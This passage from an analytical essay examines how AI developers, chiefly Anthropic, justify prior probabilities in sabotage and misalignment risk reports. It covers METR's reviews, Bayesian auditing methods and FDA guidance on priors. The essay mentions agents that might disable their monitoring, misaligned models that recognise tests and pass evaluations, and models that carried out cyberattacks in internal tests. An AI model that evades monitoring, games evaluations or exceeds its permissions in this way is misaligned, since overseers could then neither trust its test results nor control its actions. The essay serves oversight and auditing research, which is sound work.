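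Anthropic is more open about its priors in the sabotage section of the February report. Its "Prior expectations" claim covers earlier models, training incentives, and how hard researchers have found it to produce subtly or coherently misaligned models on purpose. The same claim appears in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. If people struggle to create such a model deliberately, ordinary training should be less likely to create one by accident. But the difficulty is weaker evidence if much larger training runs work differently from the researchers' experiments.

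METR (2026) reviewed that sabotage report in March and disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to catch a misaligned model (its sensitivity). The less sensitive the assessment, the more the conclusion depends on the prior. In the earlier example of an agent that might disable its monitoring, the probability fell from a prior of 10% to 4.5% because a dangerous agent had a 40% chance of passing the tests. If that chance were 80%, the probability would fall only to 8.6%.

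The report is more exact about the size of the harm than about its likelihood. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by about half or more, for instance from 2% to 3%. Anthropic describes the likelihood only in words. Such harm would be "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely checked what they did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. This commits the company to raising its likelihood rating as it hands more work to models, and readers can check whether it does.

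Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its work to society outweigh the risks, reasoning that the risks are low and that staying in business lets it do useful things. But it described the risk in words and gave no probability to multiply by the size of a harm, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

### Expected harm in the August report

By August the "prior expectations" claim had gone, and experience with earlier models had become one of several supports for a larger argument. Anthropic now divides the risk by kind of misalignment and rates each part in words:

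| Kind of misalignment | Rating before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Separate claims cover misalignment that somebody builds in deliberately, and whether the company has thought of all the important threats.

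This is an improvement, because a critic can now dispute one part at a time. But the words are imprecise, so combining the parts gives a wide range of possible risks. Suppose "very unlikely" means a probability of 1% to 5%, and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work fail 25% to 45% of the time. The chance that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment and the safeguards fail would then be between 0.25% and 2.25%.

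The "very unlikely" in the last row combines four weaker judgments. The company judged such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and again based on the alignment assessment. It judged it "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with deliberately harmful training, and again based on a review of how it trained these particular models. If "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, someone who started at 50% and treated the four judgments as independent evidence would end at about 0.6%. If the four judgments rest mostly on the same evidence, the answer stays near 15%, about 26 times higher.

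Anthropic bases one "unlikely" judgment on experience with earlier models and the other on the alignment assessment. The evidence for the two probably overlaps a good deal. Anthropic knows its earlier models were safe partly from similar assessments, so a blind spot in those assessments would weaken both judgments. Long public use is a partial check, since severe misalignment in an old model would have had time to appear. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that models might change suddenly as they grow, which would weaken the argument from experience, and that they might recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the argument from the alignment assessment.

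### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised this rating in August after disclosing that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company gave such incidents as its reason for the change, but also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

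These explanations are consistent if the incidents made the company less confident in its argument without changing any particular step in it. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. If confidence in the argument falls from 98% to 90%, the overall risk rises from about 0.2% to about 0.6%. The incidents were still new evidence about how well the company could predict what its models would do. The company was right to adjust the rating for this, and Ord and colleagues' formula supports the same adjustment.

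Readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the incidents. The February rating was mainly about Opus 4.6, while the August rating was mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic says Model 2 is noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and its staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. By the standard Anthropic set in February, the extra capability and use would have been reasons to raise the rating even without the incidents.

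The August report also contains a review by a Claude model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment. Mythos 5 was also one of the two main models the report assessed.

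Such a review could help find omissions, because a model can search far more internal messages than a person could in the same time, and people can check anything it finds. But if Mythos 5 had the kind of hidden misalignment that the report calls very unlikely, nobody could rely on its review, so a favourable review is almost no evidence against such misalignment.

### METR's reviews of the August report

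METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the evidence of alignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

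Anthropic and METR therefore gave the same rating for different reasons, which will matter for the next model. If the risk is low because training reliably produces well-behaved models, it might stay low as they become more capable. But if it is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise with every improvement, and a clean record for Mythos 5 will be a poor prior for its successors. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

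In November METR turned to automated research. Since February, Anthropic had changed its threshold to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up. The new threshold is closer to the danger METR had described in May, because AI can double the pace of research without doing all of it. In August Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than before.

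In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before models become dangerous. If METR is right, Anthropic may have failed to recognize that its models had crossed the threshold.

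The judgment was difficult even with the internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This estimate implies roughly even odds that the true figure is above two. But it describes October, and the pace in July may have been lower. On the other hand, AI may already have been speeding up research during the comparison period, which would make the increase over the original pace larger. No measurement establishes how much to adjust for either possibility.

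People outside the company had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. The public models alone fit a single jump in the spring and otherwise steady progress, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Public data therefore made progress look steadier than it was, even to outsiders who tried to form a careful prior.

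### What METR may see and publish

The terms of METR's reviews have changed several times:

| Review | What METR used from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, February Risk Report | Non-public supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit |
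| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the August report | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| November 2026, automated research | Internal report, training data, forecasts and staff interviews | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence |

Outside review of these reports began with Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. The company gave METR all of the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the company's risk rating of "very low but not negligible".

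The veto over publication during the spring review was weakened because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if none had appeared. METR said in May that it wanted to limit such control to redactions, but it still had to accept a veto in October, under terms agreed before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators.

METR had less independence in the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) explains that it worked under an unpaid agreement and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

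That same month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this promise and criticizes it, arguing that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

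METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is a reasonable but partial answer to the suspicion that it just approves whatever Anthropic writes. It still accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in 2025 and again in May, October and November 2026. METR may have been right each time, but nobody yet knows whether it would reject a rating, or whether Anthropic would let it publish the rejection.

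Wider access also gave METR evidence that it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about how to interpret and weigh evidence they cannot see.

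Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction to protect trade secrets is unavoidable. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was also partly safety, since faster progress at rival companies could increase the risk that METR was assessing.

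### What OpenAI and Google publish

The other leading developers make different kinds of claims, so their ratings can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for harmful scheming. This argument needs no prior about whether the model has hidden aims, so it is simpler than Anthropic's and closer to METR's reason for agreeing in October. The main judgment is whether test results carry over to real deployment, and the six outside reviewers found only weak support for this. Such an argument also no longer holds once a model has the missing abilities.

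OpenAI rates its models' risk level in each dangerous field, such as the "high" it gave in 2025 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These levels mainly describe what a model could help someone do, while Anthropic's ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards. A "high" from OpenAI and a "low" from Anthropic could therefore describe equally dangerous models.

METR has examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together once, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. This kind of assessment is a better basis for comparing the companies than their own documents, because one group applies the same standards to all of them.

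Cotra thinks no company's published safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI, and that the existing claims are too imprecise for outsiders to confirm or disprove. She thinks METR set a better example with its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She says a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can, although METR did not publish the prompts or code it used.

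A company that publishes more about how it judges risk is easier to criticise. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had cited the survey and shared the questions. If another developer based a rating on a conversation among its managers and published only the result, outsiders would have no questionnaire to criticise, and its judgment could look sounder than Anthropic's.

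## Ways to audit a prior

When a developer publishes its conclusion and describes its tests, an outsider can work backwards to the prior that the conclusion needs. If the developer also states its prior, outsiders can use further checks from statistics and learn from drug regulators' experience with companies that propose their own priors. These checks can show how much the conclusion depends on the prior and whether anyone has given good reasons for it, but they can't prove that the prior is correct.

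### Working backwards from the conclusion

Suppose a developer wants at most a 1% chance that its model is severely misaligned once the model has passed an evaluation that an aligned model always passes. Call the prior probability of severe misalignment π, and the chance that a misaligned model passes q. By Bayes' rule, the probability of misalignment after a pass is

πq ÷ (πq + 1 − π)

To keep this at or below a limit t, the prior has to satisfy

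π ≤ t ÷ (t + q(1 − t))

With a limit of 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Highest prior that still meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 50% |

A developer may need to be 99% sure that a model is not severely misaligned after it passes an evaluation. If a misaligned model would pass half the time, the developer has to be 98% sure before the evaluation, and a reviewer can ask what evidence supports the 98%. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, the developer has to be only 83% sure beforehand.

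The answer depends on q, the probability that a misaligned model passes the evaluation. Researchers can partly measure q by training misaligned models on purpose and counting how many pass. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 5%, they would have to test 59 such models and catch all of them. But the result would apply to models that became misaligned by accident only if the evaluation catches those models equally well.

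Repeating the evaluation helps if a misaligned model's results are independent. If it passes each evaluation half the time, its chance of passing all five is about 3%, and a prior of 24% would be low enough. But if one misaligned model in ten recognises every test and therefore passes, the chance of a misaligned model passing all five is 13%, and the prior must be at most 7%. More evaluations could then never raise the permitted prior above about 9%.

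A regulator can also choose the prior and calculate what share of misaligned models the evaluation must catch. If the prior chance of misalignment is 20%, the evaluation would have to catch 96% of misaligned models to meet the same limit.

### Trying a range of priors

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation for a range of priors that reasonable people might hold. If reviewers would accept anything from 1% to 20% for π and from 5% to 50% for q, the probability of misalignment after a pass could be from 0.05% to 11%. A developer who reported only a figure of 1% would hide most of that uncertainty.

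The analysis can also show which prior deserves the most attention. *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* tests a plan for a medical study that needed 106 participants. The plan used one prior for how often the diagnostic test detects the disease and another for how common the disease is. A small change to the first prior, equivalent to moving a bell curve a tenth of a standard deviation, moved the required number of participants to anywhere from 82 to 130. An equally small change to the second moved it only to between 104 and 108. The researchers would therefore gain more by improving the first prior.

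A sensitivity analysis depends on the range of priors someone chooses to test. Almost any conclusion looks robust if its author tries only priors close to the original, so a sceptic should be able to add others. Conservative Bayesian inference goes further by searching for the prior least favourable to the conclusion among those that fit the assessor's stated beliefs.

### How many observations a prior is worth

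Effective sample size expresses the strength of a prior as a number of observations. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials in very rare diseases* explains the general definition that Morita, Thall and Müller proposed in 2008. Under this definition, the effective sample size is the number of imaginary observations an analyst must add to a very vague version of the prior for the result to contain as much information as the actual prior.

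Two common cases have simple formulas. A Beta(a, b) prior is worth

a + b

observations, as *Bayesian Power-Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* notes. A bell-curve prior with standard deviation s, for a quantity that single observations measure with standard deviation σ, is worth

(σ ÷ s)²

The confident assessor who started from Beta(1, 9999) was therefore claiming experience equivalent to 10,000 tests. A reviewer who has never seen a Beta distribution can understand that figure and ask where the experience came from.

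The number of patients a prior is worth depends on how much the outcome varies between patients. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies in perianal fistulizing Crohn's disease* describes an expert prior with a standard deviation of 1.70. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 3.5, the prior is worth about four patients (the paper reports five). If the outcome's standard deviation is 8, the same prior is worth about 22, because each patient provides less information.

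Effective sample size measures only the strength of a prior, so a reviewer also needs to know what failure rate the prior predicts. For example, Beta(1, 9999) and Beta(100, 9900) both have an effective sample size of 10,000, but the mean failure rate is one in 10,000 uses under the first and one in 100 under the second.

A reviewer can express a prior on whether a model is misaligned as an equivalent number of passed evaluations, even though a yes-or-no claim has no failure rate. Suppose an aligned model would always pass an evaluation and a misaligned one would pass half the time, so that each pass halves the odds of misalignment. Someone who started at 50% would need between five and six independent passes to reach 2%. A developer who starts at 2% and runs one evaluation is therefore relying on a prior equivalent to more than five passes, in addition to the one evaluation actually run.

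### When results contradict the prior

A prior for a failure rate also predicts how many failures will turn up in testing. If the actual number would have been very surprising under the prior, statisticians call this prior-data conflict. They calculate the prediction by averaging over every possible failure rate θ, weighted by the prior:

m(x) = ∫ f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here f(x | θ) is the probability of the data x if the rate is θ, and m(x) is the prior predictive probability. George Box proposed in 1980 to calculate the chance of getting data at least as improbable as the data that actually turned up:

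P(m(X) ≤ m(x observed))

A very small value means that something is wrong with the prior or the statistical model, but doesn't show which. *A limit result for the prior predictive* therefore describes Box's version as unsuitable for checking the prior alone. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for prior-data conflict*, apply the calculation to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps everything the data reveal about the unknown quantity. For independent tests with a constant failure rate, this is the number of failures. The order of the failures is evidence about the model instead. For example, ten failures in a row would suggest that the tests were not independent.

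Analysts should check the model before the prior, because *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* points out that no prior can rescue a bad model. Evans and Moshonov note that enough data can overcome a prior-data conflict, but a wrong model has to be changed.

The table applies their check to the confident assessor, whose target was a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Chance of at least this many under the prior | Confidence in the target afterwards |
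|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 | 9% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 3% |

Two failures would strongly suggest that the prior was too optimistic, but zero failures could not, because an optimistic prior predicts a clean record. A pessimistic prior can fail the check with that same record. For example, Beta(10, 990) predicts about ten failures in 1,000 tests and gives a clean run a probability of only about 1 in 1,000. When failures are rare, the check is therefore much better at catching excessive pessimism than excessive optimism, although excessive optimism is the more dangerous mistake.

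Checking whether a prior conflicts with the data is worthwhile because Bayes' rule does not flag such conflicts. *It's not "prior-data conflict"* gives the example of a prior centred on 0 and a measurement of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Combining them gives a posterior mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, which looks more precise than either source but is far from both.

### Sceptical priors in clinical trials

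Drug companies have an interest in optimistic priors about their own products, but independent experts can be optimistic too. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* discusses a trial of pyrimethamine, a drug meant to prevent toxoplasmosis. Researchers asked experts for their priors and later analysed what would have happened if the trial's monitors had used them. The experts expected the drug to work so well that the monitors would probably have stopped the trial later with these priors than with a flat one.

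A sceptical prior counters this by starting from doubt. David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues developed a Bayesian framework for clinical trials in 1994 that used both sceptical and enthusiastic priors. In a common version, the sceptical prior is a bell curve centred on no effect, with only a 5% chance that the effect is as large as the trial's designers hope. If they hope for an effect of δ, the standard deviation of the prior is

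δ ÷ 1.645

Suppose a company hopes that its drug will raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The sceptical prior is centred on zero and an enthusiastic prior is centred on 10, both with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The trial then finds an improvement of 10 points, with a standard error of 4.

| Prior | Chance of any benefit | Chance of a benefit above 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 98.2% | 72% |
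| Flat | 99.4% | 89% |
| Enthusiastic | 99.9% | 93% |

All three indicate that the drug probably helps, so the company's optimism hardly affects that conclusion. They differ more on whether the benefit is large, so a regulator who cares about that should ask for more data.

The two priors also help researchers decide whether to stop a trial early. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* recommends stopping for success only when the results would convince a sceptic, and stopping for failure only when they would convince an enthusiast. British researchers used this approach in two radiotherapy trials known as CHART. According to *External data required timely response by the Trial Steering-Data Monitoring Committee*, neither trial stopped recruiting early, because no annual review had enough evidence to change the minds of the sceptics or the enthusiasts.

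Someone still has to decide how sceptical to be. *A Bayesian re-assessment of two Phase II trials of gemcitabine* uses the same 5% but describes the figure as arbitrary. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* states that a sceptical prior also needs evidence, for instance from trials of similar drugs.

The labels "sceptical" and "neutral" can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI system a 5% chance of meeting a target of 1 failure in 10,000 uses, which is a prior of about Beta(1, 513). After 1,000 tests without a failure, the sceptic is 14% sure that the system meets the target. An agnostic assessor who starts with the supposedly neutral uniform prior is only 9.5% sure, because under that prior the initial chance of meeting the target was 1 in 10,000. An auditor should therefore check what a prior implies about the claim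 before accepting that it is neutral or sceptical.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which advises companies that want to use Bayesian methods to show that a drug works. This draft guidance is not binding, and the FDA labels it "not for implementation", but it is a detailed model of how a regulator can examine a prior that comes from an interested party.

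Before the trial, the company should write down and justify the whole prior. It should define in advance which earlier studies are eligible, then list those it used and those it left out, with reasons. It must include evidence against the drug in its evaluation and explain how it avoided picking the most favourable studies. The FDA also suggests that companies can sometimes decide how to use earlier trials before they know those trials' results.

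The company should then report the prior's effective sample size, repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors, and simulate what would happen if the prior and the trial results conflicted. Before any formal expert elicitation, it should consult the agency and fix the method.

Drug companies often want to reuse older data, as AI developers do when they count tests of an earlier model. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, combined data from an earlier trial with data from their main one, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. The FDA warns about cases where the old data alone would settle the question. For example, the evidence from adults could be so strong that a drug would be approved for children whatever the trial in children found. In such cases, the company should give the old data less weight.

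One way to discount evidence from an earlier AI model is to multiply its sample size by a fixed factor. At a factor of 0.1, 10,000 clean tests of the earlier model would count as 1,000 tests of the new one. Another way is to use a mixture prior, which combines a confident prior with a cautious one and adjusts their weights as test results come in. Suppose a developer gives 90% weight to Beta(1, 9999), which has a mean failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and 10% to Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1 in 100. Three failures in 1,000 tests would cut the weight on the confident prior from 90% to about 8%. A clean record would raise it to 99%, so the mixture guards against overconfidence only if the tests turn up failures.

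Regulators normally require a trial design that would wrongly declare a useless drug effective at most 2.5% of the time. The biggest change in the FDA's draft guidance is that it no longer insists on this limit when the prior contains substantial information. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this a major break in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. They support the change but acknowledge the worry that companies will choose favourable priors. They propose that companies state the prior clearly and that readers be able to see how it influences the result.

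The drug industry's trade group also welcomed the draft, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But the biostatistician Scott Evans (a different Evans from the one who studied prior-data conflict) and his colleagues argued that wider use of Bayesian methods could compromise the integrity and reliability of trial results (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). One of their concerns was that priors specific to a company or investigator would make trials less objective.

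Gelman (2026) argues in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* that companies must be open about their priors because a bad prior can produce a bad conclusion. A reader of his post objected that the real problem was the companies' conflict of interest, and that the regulator should choose the prior. Gelman answered that companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size they plan for, so they can propose the prior too if the regulator examines their reasons.

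That answer depends on the FDA's power to refuse to approve a drug if it rejects the prior, whereas METR can only publish its disagreement with an AI developer. Drug trials also measure recovery, which happens often enough for the data to correct a bad prior, while severe AI failures are too rare for this. AI developers could still adopt most of the FDA's documentation rules now, since these only require writing down the reasons for a prior and the evidence it excludes.

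### Procedures that make a prior harder to bend

Someone who wants a particular answer can adjust a prior until it passes the statistical checks. Several procedures make this harder, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

Scoring an expert's past estimates is the best-supported way to audit a prior. Weather forecasters who learn their results every day are well calibrated, and Cooke's studies found lasting differences in how well experts estimate, which can be partly detected with seed questions (test questions whose answers can be checked). A developer could record probabilistic forecasts of results it will soon learn, such as how often a monitor catches staged sabotage or whether the next model crosses a capability threshold, and publish the scores each year.

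Good evidence also supports letting an outside party choose the experts and word the questions. The forensic studies showed that experts' estimates can depend on who hires them, and those willing to work for one side may already differ from the rest. SSHAC similarly stops advocates of a model from deciding its weight. But an outsider who depends on the developer for future work also has a stake in the result, so it would be better for a regulator or an industry-wide fund to pay.

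A survey's wording and sample size also matter. After reviewing Anthropic's staff survey, METR recommended different framing, more participants and finer answer options. A survey of 16 people has a 19% chance of missing a worrying view held by one employee in ten. Barrett and colleagues also propose bringing in outside challengers whose job is to find flaws in the safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

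A clinical trial illustrates why a panel should publish its full range of answers, including dissent. Before a British trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer, researchers asked experts how they expected death rates to compare with those under conventional radiation. The results were consistent with the minority view. If the researchers had recorded only the majority view, nobody could have learned that some experts had predicted the result, though one trial can't show that minorities are usually right.

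Summaries can hide large disagreements. Suppose seven of nine experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the other two put it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 2.3%. A developer could truthfully publish either, but readers would need all nine estimates to see that two experts consider a disaster a hundred times more likely than the others do.

The case for writing the prior down before the results arrive is mostly common sense. The engineers who predicted the Boston embankment's failure in advance did much worse than researchers who calculated it after seeing the measurements, though these were different tasks. A written prior at least prevents people from changing it unnoticed. The document should also state which results would make its authors abandon the prior, such as two failures in 1,000 tests. A prior may need revision after the data arrive, as Gelman and colleagues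 point out, and a rule set in advance makes it easier to tell an honest revision from a convenient one.

The case for collecting answers anonymously has the weakest evidence, because the malware pilot couldn't show whether experts who changed their estimates had learned something or just conformed. The pressure to conform could be greater for people whose employer wants to release a product. But complete anonymity would prevent anyone from scoring individuals or asking what they meant. An outside party could solve both problems by giving each person a code number and handling the follow-up questions itself.

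### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of figures or a verbal rating such as "unlikely". Signatories also agree to independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary.

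California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. As enacted, the law doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators or state any probability. They may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

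The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This could deter a company from publishing a number it doesn't believe, but it is less likely to affect a motivated prior that its staff sincerely hold. A written record of how they chose the prior would help a court or regulator judge whether it was reasonable, but neither the Code nor the California law specifically requires a company to fix a prior before testing.

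### Publishing the evidence

Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI developers is premature, because no one has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted method for checking it. She thinks outside evaluators should work more like scientists, who propose hypotheses, look for evidence and publish what they find. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie.

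She expects this to make it easier to judge the evaluators and to help developers learn from each other. Competitors face legal and social barriers to exchanging detailed information privately, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which tend to be too vague to copy. She also wants scientists outside the companies to help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have less to gain from fast progress than the companies' employees do. They can't contribute much while the companies have nearly all the information.

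The main objections concern confidentiality and security. According to an AI-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR itself accepts that disclosure could leak competitive information and give developers a reason not to look for risks. It suggests tiered disclosure as a compromise, with some information going only to governments, selected researchers or trusted intermediaries. Publishing test questions could also spoil the tests, because future models might learn to recognise them from their training data. In the reverse calculation, that would raise q, the chance that a misaligned model passes, so the developer would need an even lower prior to reach the same conclusion.

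Giving more outsiders access to secrets also gives attackers more targets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held unreleased models or training methods would be a more valuable target.

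These objections are strong for training methods, test questions and model weights, but much weaker for priors. A developer can publish its prior probability, the comparison cases behind it, the wording of its survey, the full range of answers and how other priors would change the result without helping anyone build or attack a model. If a comparison case is secret, the developer can withhold it and say how much the estimate changes without it.
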